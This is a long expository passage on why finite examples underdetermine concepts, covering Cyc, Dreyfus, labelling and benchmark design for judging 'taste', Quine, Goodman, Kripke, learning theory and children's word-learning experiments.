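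In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2025, according to Yuxi Liu's history published that year, it had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and contained some 30 million assertions. The assertions were hard to combine. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, retells the story of Fred, who was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had an assertion that people have no electrical parts, but its program treated the razor as part of "Fred while shaving", so it asked whether Fred was still a person. The staff eventually divided the assertions into thousands of separate contexts, because an assertion that is true in one situation may be false in another.

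Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but people went on writing most of its knowledge by hand. His company found customers, including a hospital that used Cyc to search patient records for research. In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, Lenat argued that Cyc could still be valuable alongside language models because it can show every step from its assertions to a conclusion. Being able to show these steps is a real advantage, but it falls short of the general common sense he set out to build.

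### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long predicted that projects of this kind would fail. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that a fact is useful only to someone who can tell when it is relevant. Adding rules about relevance does not help, because someone must judge when those rules apply, which is Ryle's regress again. Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because they have bodies and needs, and are in situations that already matter to them. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart added that beginners follow rules, but experts respond in ways they have learned from thousands of earlier situations. An expert who has to supply rules will therefore go back to the kind beginners use.

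The difficulties of expert systems and Cyc support much of this. Today's most capable systems learned from huge numbers of examples, without anyone writing down rules of relevance for them. Dreyfus also inferred that a machine without a body or a human life would lack everyday understanding, but language models now handle ordinary conversation about meals, quarrels and embarrassment. He was right that people could not write the knowledge out as rules, but this did not mean that a machine could not acquire it another way.

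Collins made a similar prediction in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), where he argued that no computer would be fluent in a natural language unless it was embedded in human society. Language models may refute him, or training on billions of people's writing may count as a second-hand way of being embedded. In either case, a good deal of collective knowledge evidently leaves traces in text. Dreyfus had a subtler worry, that a neural network without our bodies and needs might generalise from its examples differently from us. Fluency does not rule this out, since two learners can talk alike about familiar cases and differ over new ones.

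### What labels record

Learning from examples avoids the need to interview experts about how they apply a concept. A plant pathologist who cannot say how she recognises a disease can still name it on each plant, and a program can look for a pattern that connects the plants to the names. Similarly, developers can use people's choices to try to infer what people value.

The labels record her judgment only on the plants she saw. If a hundred people label remarks made at dinner parties as rude or polite, the labels contain little information about what is rude in an email or at a funeral, although the same people could judge that at once.

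Labels also reflect whatever else influenced the person giving them. In some tasks people barely agree. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how people will rate foods, uses ratings from 627 untrained tasters. Their agreement was only 0.077, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel's average ranking was far more reliable, at 0.825, because individual quirks and lapses of attention largely cancelled out. Averaging works well when people share a standard but apply it carelessly. But if they come from communities with different ideas of rudeness, for example, the average may be a standard that none of them holds.

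Discussion can also help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they reported strong confidence in. On the remaining 92 pairs, the estimated agreement between humans was 77 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent. The filtering gives cleaner labels but leaves out the difficult comparisons, where a learner may most need guidance.

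Even careful experts' labels can mislead a learner if the examples are badly arranged. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, checked 250 pairs of designs that three human experts had compared. The preferred design came first in 95.6 per cent of the pairs, so a program could get that score by always choosing the first design. A clue in the file names was enough to score 91.2 per cent. A learner trained on these pairs could therefore match the experts' choices almost perfectly without learning anything about design.

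### Tacit judgment in current models

Scientists use the word "taste" for their judgment of which problems and experiments are worth their time. *TastyBench*, a proposed test of this judgment, defines it in terms of decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. Researchers normally acquire taste over years of working with others, so testing language models for it is a good way to look for tacit knowledge in them.

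*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test proposed each experiment in words, a separate AI system wrote and ran the code, and the model read the results and decided what to try next. It had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem, drawn from 24 experts who worked under the same limits without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

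They mainly measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 5.5 did not need a list of rules for choosing experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the skill may be a by-product of models' general improvement.

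Opus 5.5 may choose good experiments in a different way from the experts. The strongest humans began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The models also had a clear signal, because they could see a score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. *TasteVal* does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

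Models do less well when the standard belongs to a particular organisation. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

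*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same test, the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at picking up patterns from examples. The researchers gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it to design a graphic. It produced a chart cluttered with too much information, whereas an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. The examples did not show what Epoch's designers had considered and left out.

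Some of this knowledge was tacit only in Collins's relational sense, since Epoch's staff could write down much of their standard as a list of grading points. The test also gave the models little chance to learn the rest. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model in the October round received about as much context as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each task with no human help. A new designer, by contrast, can learn from a colleague that a first chart is too crowded and make the next one simpler.

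## Why does a finite set of examples fail to fix a concept?

Showing the models more of Epoch's graphics, including drafts its designers had rejected, would probably have helped. But as with Max the Dalmatian, other concepts would still have fitted the examples. Philosophers have used strange invented concepts to show how serious this problem is, and computer scientists have measured it by counting.

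### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has studied before. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit". Once she has worked out the words for "yes" and "no", she can test her guess by asking "Gavagai?" whenever an animal appears. The speaker says yes to a brown rabbit and a white one, and no to an owl.

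These answers rule out "animal" and "white thing", but not "undetached rabbit part", because whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an ear or a leg still attached to it. They also do not rule out "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. A child who thinks that "dog" means every dog except Labradors can be corrected by hearing a Labrador called a dog, but no animal could show the linguist that "gavagai" means rabbits and not attached parts of rabbits.

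The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole rabbit. Quine answered that this assumes she has translated "the same as" correctly. If the phrase means "part of the same rabbit as", someone talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. She can always change both translations together to fit the answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on this test, and Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine. His defenders can always adjust the translation again, though the translation gets odder each time.

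Quine agreed that a real translator would write "rabbit", because she would assume that the speaker is sensible and sees the world much as she does. His student Donald Davidson based an account of understanding on this assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity. He pointed out that we have to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. If a woman calls emeralds "blue", she may mean green by the word, or she may be wrong about emeralds. We apply the principle of charity by preferring the interpretation that makes the most sense of her as a rational person.

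Davidson thought that charity leaves more than one interpretation open. "Rome is a city in Italy" stays true if we take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He compared the choice to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where either scale works if we use it consistently. Charity rules out many absurd translations, but only for an interpreter who already shares much of the speaker's outlook. A machine could use it only if what made sense to the machine was close to what makes sense to us.

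### Is there a fact to find?

So far, the story of the linguist shows that translation is underdetermined, meaning that her evidence fits several translations, though one of them may be true. Quine drew the stronger conclusion that translation is indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes any one translation the true one. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence in physics also fits more than one theory, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees.

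Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference. He thought that even if we chose one theory of physics and took every physical fact as given, including what each neuron in the speaker's brain is doing, the rival translations would still fit all the facts. He also held that the physical facts determine every other fact. If they leave the choice of translation open, then no fact makes one translation right and the others wrong.

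Scott Soames, in *The Place of Quine* (2023), suspects that this argument seems plausible only because "determine" changes its meaning halfway through. Byrne (2023), in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, distinguishes two readings. On the first, the physical facts determine the other facts if the others could not have been different unless the physical facts were different too. That makes it plausible that physics determines everything, but Quine has given no reason to think that it leaves meaning open. On the second, the physical facts determine the others if someone could deduce the others from them by reasoning alone. Perhaps nobody could deduce the meaning of "gavagai" this way, but nobody could deduce from particle physics that Soames owns a blue car either, and that is no reason to doubt that there is a fact about who owns it.

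Byrne doubts that this was Quine's argument, since it would make almost everything indeterminate, including who owns which car. He thinks Quine relied more on the claim that nothing in meaning goes beyond what people can observe of one another's behaviour, because we all learn to speak by observing it. Byrne finds this weak too. We learned about atoms from what we could observe, but it does not follow that what we observe determines the facts about atoms. He sees more hope for a version in which meaning depends on how people use words more broadly, possibly including their use in silent thought.

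Soames's objection seems right to me only as far as it goes: it blocks the step to indeterminacy and leaves the underdetermination standing.

If Quine was right, the problem applies to people as much as to machines. He accepted that if there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, there is none about a neighbour's word "rabbit" either. Nobody could then blame a machine for failing to find the one true meaning of "harm", because there would be none. But developers ordinarily assume that there is a right answer, at least for most cases, and worry that the examples do not lead the machine to it.

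### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's argument, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is about prediction. If someone examines a thousand emeralds and finds them all green, we take this as good evidence that all emeralds are green. It is natural to think that any generalisation gains support from its instances in this way. Goodman showed that this cannot be right by inventing the word "grue". To define it we have to pick a date, say the start of 2030:

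*A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue.*

Something is grue if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so they are also grue. If instances always support a generalisation, these emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined in 2030 or later will be blue. No emerald has to change colour for this to be true. Another thousand green emeralds examined before 2030 would also fit both generalisations, and if the first emerald examined in 2030 is green, we can define a similar word with 2040 in place of 2030.

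Most people's first thought is that "green" is simpler, because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman answered by adding the word "bleen", for things that someone examines before 2030 and that are blue, or that nobody examines before 2030 and that are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our word like this:

*A thing is green if someone examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is bleen.*

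For this speaker, "green" is the complicated word with a date in it, so which of the two is simpler depends on the words we start with. We can see that a stone is green without looking at a calendar, but that is a fact about human eyes and brains. It explains why people prefer "green" but doesn't show that every learner must. Measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program has the same problem, because the length depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but with few examples that amount can decide which concept counts as simplest.

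Goodman's own solution was to rely on words that people have often used in successful predictions, as they have with "green" but not "grue." This describes our practice well, but it means that a learner gets the preference for "green" from a community rather than from the examples of emeralds.

David Lewis answered that some properties are natural, meaning that the things that have them really are alike, and that when several interpretations of a word fit its use, the word refers to the most natural one. Grue things, he wrote, "are not all of a kind" as bits of gold are. He used the same idea against a later argument by Hilary Putnam, who claimed that we can change what all our words refer to, much as Davidson did with "Rome", and still keep every sentence true. Putnam added that stating a further condition on reference only gives us more words to reinterpret. Lewis held that naturalness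 limits what words refer to whether or not anyone states it.

If Lewis was right, there is a fact about whether we mean green or grue, but only a learner that also tends to prefer natural properties will find it. Quine suggested that evolution has given people a tendency like this, since animals that grouped things badly would have died young. The tendency is probably most reliable for things like rabbits and gold. It is less clear that rude remarks or harmful acts resemble one another independently of human interests.

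### How the world helps

In the 1970s, before he made that argument, Putnam held that the world helps to fix what words refer to. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its rivers and lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam thought that "water" even then referred to H₂O on Earth and to the other liquid on the other planet, because people use the word for whatever is the same stuff as the samples around them, and what counts as the same stuff depends on its chemical makeup. Kripke argued similarly about names and words such as "gold" and "tiger", which speakers pass on to one another in a chain that goes back to the things themselves. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it makes reference depend partly on things outside the speaker's head.

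Externalism also supplies facts that Quine left out. Soames (1999) notes in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference* that a word's reference depends on how earlier speakers used it and the circumstances in which people introduced it, as well as on how people behave now.

A few examples can fix what a word like "gold" refers to, even if the learner doesn't know what gold is. A child who has seen three gold rings can use the word to refer to an element whose atomic number she has never heard of. But the rings are also samples of metal, jewellery and yellow things, and the word picks out the element usually because that is what people are interested in when they use it. "Rude" and "game" have no underlying chemical structure to settle the cases that the examples leave open. Even when such a structure fixes what a word refers to, a learner may sort new cases wrongly,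 as people did for centuries when they mistook fool's gold for gold.

### Plus and quus

Kripke raised a stranger doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should be 5, if you are using "plus" as you have always used it. By "plus", he suggests, you have always meant quus:

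*x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;*
*x quus y = 5 otherwise.*

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that you remember your past perfectly. He asks what fact about you made it true that you meant plus, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains. You may cite anything you have ever done or thought, and if you still can't find such a fact, he concludes that none exists.

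If you say that you learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, the sceptic can ask whether by "count" you meant something that matches ordinary counting only for small heaps. Kripke argued that it doesn't help to call plus the simpler hypothesis, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, but the sceptic is asking what would make either of them true.

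A more promising reply is that you were already disposed to say 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objected that your dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything you are disposed to do. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, we want to say that he is adding badly, but his dispositions match some other function perfectly.

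Defenders of dispositions can appeal to what a person would say with unlimited time, memory and attention, but they must describe those ideal conditions without simply defining them as the ones in which the person would give the right sum. Kripke also objected that what you mean determines what you ought to answer, whereas a disposition concerns only what you would answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports a long dispute over whether meaning involves an "ought" of this kind.

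Kripke also considered machines. A calculator that runs out of digits gives an error or a wrong answer for very large numbers. We call this a limit of the machine and still say that it adds, because we know what its designers built it to do. We cannot tell from its circuits alone which of its answers are mistakes.

Kripke called the idea that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable". On his reading, Wittgenstein escaped it by appealing to a community's practice. We say that a child means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when she answers 5 to 68 + 57. This explains well why we call some answers wrong. But a community has also done only a finite number of sums, and its past answers fit a version of quus that differs from addition starting at some larger number. This does not refute Kripke, who did not offer practice as the missing fact,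 but it does mean that other people can correct a learner only on cases that come up.

These arguments differ in what more evidence could achieve. More evidence would not help Quine's linguist, because her rival translations agree about every situation she could arrange. In Goodman's case, the first emerald examined in 2030 will decide between green and grue, but too late for anyone who had to predict its colour. Kripke's sceptic grants all the evidence and asks what fact it is evidence for. Goodman's argument is closest to the situation of someone training a machine, because the rival concepts agree on the examples now and will disagree about particular cases later.

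### Counting the concepts

Goodman needed only one strange rival concept to make his point, but in a small example we can count all the possible concepts. Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms are edible from three yes-or-no attributes: whether the cap is red, whether it has spots, and whether the mushroom grows on wood. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of mushroom. A concept is any way of dividing the 8 kinds into edible and inedible. Each kind can go on either side, so there are 2^8 = 256 concepts.

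Now an expert starts labelling the kinds. Each label rules out half of the concepts that were left:

| Kinds labelled | Concepts that still fit | Concepts among these that make any given unlabelled kind edible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | (no kinds left) |

Four labels rule out 240 of the 256 concepts. Of the 16 that remain, 8 classify any given unlabelled mushroom as edible and 8 classify it as inedible, so the program has no more information about the unlabelled mushrooms than it had at the start. Even after seven labels, the eighth kind is equally likely to be edible or inedible.

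So no method of guessing is better than any other if we average over all the concepts that fit. With four kinds left to guess, a program that copies the label of the most similar mushroom gets two right on average across the 16 concepts. So does a program that always picks the opposite label. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, one of the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over every possible concept, with equal weight for each, all learners do equally well on cases they have not seen, and they get half of them right when the answer is yes or no.

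With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^n kinds of thing and 2^(2^n) concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* applies this to black-and-white images 256 pixels wide and 256 high. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits, and 2^(2^65536) concepts that could sort them into two groups. A program with no preference among those concepts would have to see every possible image before it could be sure which concept its teacher had in mind.

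Programs do learn to recognise things in pictures, so they must favour some concepts over others. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, also by Yudkowsky, uses an example from a textbook by Tom Mitchell to show how far such a preference can narrow the choice. A program is learning which days are good for tennis from the sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and the temperature, humidity and wind, which have two possible values each. That makes 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts. The program considers only rules that, for each attribute, either require one value or accept any, such as "warm, with high humidity". There are 108 of these, or 109 including the rule that no day is good.

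Adding water temperature as a fifth attribute raises the number of such rules only to 325. If each new example rules out about half of the remaining rules, nine examples are enough to find the right one. But a program restricted to these rules can never learn "sunny or warm", which is not a rule of this kind.

### What learning theory guarantees

Leslie Valiant made this trade-off exact in 1984 with a theory of what he called probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. It does not ask a learner to find exactly the right concept. It asks the learner to be wrong on no more than a small fraction ε of cases, and to achieve this with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses, that the true concept is one of them, and that the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all the examples. Then the following number of random examples,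 m, is enough:

*m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))*

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. To prove the formula, we call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a bad hypothesis fits one random example is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of fitting m of them is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

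Things with 20 yes-or-no attributes come in 2^20 = 1,048,576 kinds. We want the learner to be wrong on at most 10 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence, so ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Suppose first that the concept is a conjunction, such as "has attribute 3, has attribute 7 and lacks attribute 12". A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each attribute, so there are 3^20 hypotheses, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of 3^20 is only about 22, and ln(1/0.05) is about 3. The formula gives 10 × (22 + 3), so about 250 examples are enough.

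If we allow any concept, there are 2^1,048,576 hypotheses. The logarithm is now about 727,000, so the formula gives about 7.3 million examples, seven times the number of kinds. This is more than necessary, since a learner that memorised every label could manage with fewer. But it would still have to see most of the kinds, because the ones it had seen would give it no information about the others. Restricting the learner to conjunctions reduces the formula's figure from millions of examples to 250.

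The guarantee allows the learner to be wrong on 10 per cent of cases, and these may all be of one kind. If surgery makes up 1 per cent of the cases in a collection about harm, the learner could be wrong about every operation and still stay within that limit.

The guarantee also covers only new cases that come from the same distribution as the examples. Valiant's theory works for any distribution, as long as the distribution stays the same. If a program learned from 250 cases in one hospital and then worked in a prison, the formula would not bound its error rate there. A learner may still do well on the new cases, but only if its preferences happen to suit them.

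Large neural networks show that a learner can usefully favour some hypotheses without being limited to a short list of them. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-classifying networks on 50,000 pictures with random labels, and the networks learned every label. They could evidently represent concepts with no pattern, so a formula that counts hypotheses guarantees almost nothing about how well they will classify new photographs. Yet the same kinds of network did classify new photographs well after training on the true labels. Something in how they learned must have favoured patterns that carry over to new pictures.

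*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* concludes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias", since bias rules out far more concepts than the examples do. No useful learner chooses at random among the concepts that fit its examples, so a machine will not almost certainly learn the wrong concept just because the wrong ones vastly outnumber the right one. Children learning "dog" face just as many rival concepts, and their biases usually lead them close to what adults mean. To find out whether a machine's biases suit our concepts as well, we have to study the machine, above all on cases that the likely rival concepts classify differently.

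## How do people learn a word from a few examples, and do language models do the same?

Psychologists study children's biases by teaching them invented words. No child has heard "fep" before, so how a child interprets it after one or two examples must come from those examples and from what the child already expected words to mean.

### Biases in children

Quine's linguist could not rule out that "gavagai" meant an attached part of a rabbit, but young children hardly seem to consider such meanings. In 1988 Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel found that three-year-olds took a new word to name a whole object rather than a noticeable part of it. This whole-object bias rules out meanings such as "the front half of a dog".

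Four years earlier, Markman and Jean Hutchinson had taught three-year-olds a new word for a familiar thing, such as a German shepherd, and looked at what else they applied it to. The children preferred a poodle to a bone. Although dogs and bones often turn up together, the children expected a word to cover things of one kind. Psychologists call this expectation the taxonomic bias, and it rules out meanings such as "spotted things" and "running things".

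Children also pay attention to shape. When Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones taught two-year-olds a name for an object, the children extended it to things with the same shape more readily than to things with the same texture, size or colour.

People also tend to name things at a middle level of generality, which psychologists call the basic level. Most of us would call Max a dog rather than a Dalmatian or an animal. In 1990 Sandra Waxman showed preschool children three members of a category, such as a collie, a terrier and a setter, and asked them to find more. According to the summary in *Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018), giving the category a new name helped the children when the examples were different kinds of dog or different kinds of animal. When the examples all came from one narrow kind, the name made the children less accurate, as if they expected a new word to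 cover more.

None of these biases is enough for a child to work out whether a word applied to Max means "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". All three words name kinds of thing and apply to Max as a whole object. Shape doesn't separate "Dalmatian" from "dog", because Dalmatians and other dogs all have roughly his shape. A child who always followed the basic-level bias would choose "dog" and could never learn the other two words.

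Children sometimes learn a new word by assuming that each thing has only one name. In a 1978 study by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, an adult pointed children towards two trays and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive green of the other tray, and about half remembered the word five weeks later. But the same assumption would mislead a child who already calls Max a dog into thinking that "Dalmatian" must be the name of something else.

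Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* that hearing more examples of a word does not rule out broader meanings. No matter how many Labradors someone calls "fep", the word might still mean "dog", because the other breeds may not have come up yet.

### A suspicious coincidence

If every fep you have seen is a Dalmatian, though, you will start to suspect that "fep" means "Dalmatian". If the word covered all dogs, it would be odd for four examples in a row to be the same breed. Xu and Tenenbaum modeled this reasoning with Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

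The model needs a set of hypotheses, each of which is a possible extension for the word. It gives each hypothesis *h* a prior probability, *p(h)*, which is how plausible that meaning is before anyone gives an example. It also needs the likelihood, *p(X | h)*, which is the chance of getting the examples *X* if *h* is the right meaning. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total for all the hypotheses gives the probability of *h* after the examples:

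*p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)*

To get the likelihood, the model assumes that someone drew the examples at random from the things the word covers. If a word covers 10 things, each has a 1 in 10 chance of being the next example. For *n* examples that all fit the hypothesis, the likelihood is therefore:

*p(X | h) = (1/size(h))ⁿ*

A hypothesis has zero likelihood if any example does not fit it. Under the size principle, narrow hypotheses that fit all the examples get a higher likelihood than broad ones, and each new example multiplies their advantage.

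Suppose the world has only nine animals: three Dalmatians, three other dogs and three animals that are not dogs. "Dalmatian" covers 3 of them, "dog" covers 6 and "animal" covers 9. We give the three meanings equal priors, so only the likelihoods matter. After one Dalmatian as an example, the likelihoods are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/9, which add up to 11/18. Dividing each by this total gives posterior probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. After three Dalmatians, the likelihoods are 1/27, 1/216 and 1/729, and we divide by their total in the same way.

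| Examples of "fep" | "Dalmatian" | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Three Dalmatians | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| A Dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier | 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The second and third Dalmatians make "Dalmatian" a much more probable meaning of "fep", even though they rule nothing out. The chance that a poodle is also a fep is the total probability of the meanings that include poodles. It falls from 0.45 after one Dalmatian to 0.14 after three.

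These figures depend on the prior. Suppose the learner has a basic-level bias and starts by treating "dog" as four times as probable as each of the other meanings. The chance that a poodle is a fep is then 0.70 after one Dalmatian and falls to 0.35 after three. The bias guides the first guess, but enough examples can overcome it, so a child who learns this way can prefer words like "dog" and still learn "Dalmatian".

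The size principle works only with a prior that excludes most hypotheses. If a learner gave the same prior to all 512 ways of dividing nine animals into feps and others, the most probable meaning would always be the smallest set that fits, which contains only the examples, so the learner would never apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum avoided this by asking adults how similar objects were and grouping the objects into a tree, with the most similar joined first. Only the groups in the tree counted as possible meanings. For the 15 animals in their experiments, that left 12 hypotheses out of more than 30,000 possible sets, according to Jenkins and colleagues.

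### Helping Mr Frog

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the model with 22 university students, who had to help a puppet called Mr Frog get the objects he wanted. Mr Frog spoke another language. The students saw one or three photographs of objects named by a word in that language, such as "fep", and then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. These included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four animals of other kinds, with similar sets for green peppers and yellow trucks.

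After seeing one example, the students chose 96 per cent of the objects of the same narrow kind (the other Dalmatians, for instance), 76 per cent of those at the basic level (the other dogs) and 9 per cent of those that shared only the broad category. After seeing three examples of the same narrow kind, they still chose 95 per cent of the objects of that kind, but only 16 per cent of those at the basic level. After seeing three different dogs, they chose nearly all the dogs and hardly any other animals. After seeing three different animals, they chose most of the animals.

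Children aged three and a half to five did something similar with toys, although their choices were less consistent. Choosing from 24 objects may have been too hard for them, so in a further experiment with 36 children, the experimenter held up ten toys and asked of each one, "Is this a fep?" Every child had heard the word three times, either for the same toy or once for each of three very similar toys. The children who had seen one toy accepted 40 per cent of the basic-level matches, while those who had seen three accepted 6 per cent. The two groups should have behaved alike if the children were only counting how often the word went with certain features.

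The children were much less willing than the adults to extend a word from one Dalmatian to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people may acquire the basic-level bias as they discover how words usually work. If so, adults can learn a word from one example partly because of what they learned from earlier words.

The people in the experiments mainly had to work out which of their existing concepts went with the new word, which is a narrower task than learning a concept from nothing. The adults already had the concept of a dog, and the children were at least familiar with dogs. They also had to learn only which things the word applied to. A child can pick out all the animals on a table without knowing that animals breathe and grow, or even that every dog is an animal.

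### Does the effect hold up?

The drop from 76 to 16 per cent became known as the suspicious-coincidence effect. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) offered a different explanation for it, which was that they thought it came from ordinary attention and memory. When three green peppers lie next to one another, people compare them and notice small details they share. They look for those details in the other peppers and reject any that lack them. But outside a laboratory, people usually meet the examples of a word one at a time.

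Spencer and colleagues first repeated the experiment with the photographs side by side. Adults chose 48 per cent of the basic-level matches after one example and 11 per cent after three. The effect reversed when another group saw the three photographs in sequence, for a second each. This group chose 31 per cent after one example and 53 per cent after three. A final group saw six examples in sequence, which by the size principle should have made them very cautious, but they chose 52 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after one.

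The experiments that seemed to be a serious problem for the Bayesian model had changed the order of the trials as well as the timing. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the single examples before the sets of three, while people who saw the photographs in sequence started with the sets of three or six. Lewis and Frank separated the effects of timing and order by running 12 experiments with 50 online participants each. They also varied whether the trials came in blocks and whether the same word was used again for the same kind of object. The table gives the effect size in standard deviations. A positive number means that people chose fewer basic-level matches after three examples than after one.

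| | Single example first | Three examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs side by side | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Photographs in sequence | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The effect was large when people saw the single example first, however the photographs were presented, but it disappeared or reversed when they saw the three examples first. Lewis and Frank think that people who had already seen three Dalmatians treated the next one as a fourth example, and so generalized cautiously from it too. The size principle would then explain why they chose so few other dogs. It is less clear why it made no difference whether the fourth Dalmatian had the same name as the first three. Lewis and Frank suggest that people paid little attention to the names because they were not tested on them. Their explanation for the small reversal in the bottom right of the table is speculative.

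The critics have since built a detailed model of attention and memory, which Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues present in *Learning Words in Space and Time*. It fits the results of the 2011 experiments better than the Bayesian model, and it reproduces the reversal, which the Bayesian model cannot. But those experiments changed timing and order together, so we can't tell from the fit which one mattered.

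The results for children are harder to explain. In a 2015 study, Jenkins and colleagues repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's last experiment with 41 children and asked the parents which of the 30 kinds of toy their child could name or recognise. The Bayesian account predicts that children who know more categories will show a stronger effect, because they have more narrow meanings to consider. The researchers confirmed that the model predicts this by running it on 1,000 simulated children. But among the real children, it was those who knew fewer categories who showed the effect, accepting 26 per cent of the basic-level matches after one example and none after three, while those who knew more showed no difference. A second experiment, in which the researchers put ribbons on some of the toys to make them easier to tell apart, had a similar result.

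Trial order cannot explain the pattern, since each child saw either only single examples or only sets of three. Each group had only about ten children, but the pattern appeared twice. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that children's knowledge of how words are built may play a part. Many English names for narrow kinds are compounds, such as "sheepdog" and "delivery truck". A child who has noticed this might doubt that a short word like "fep" is the name of a breed.

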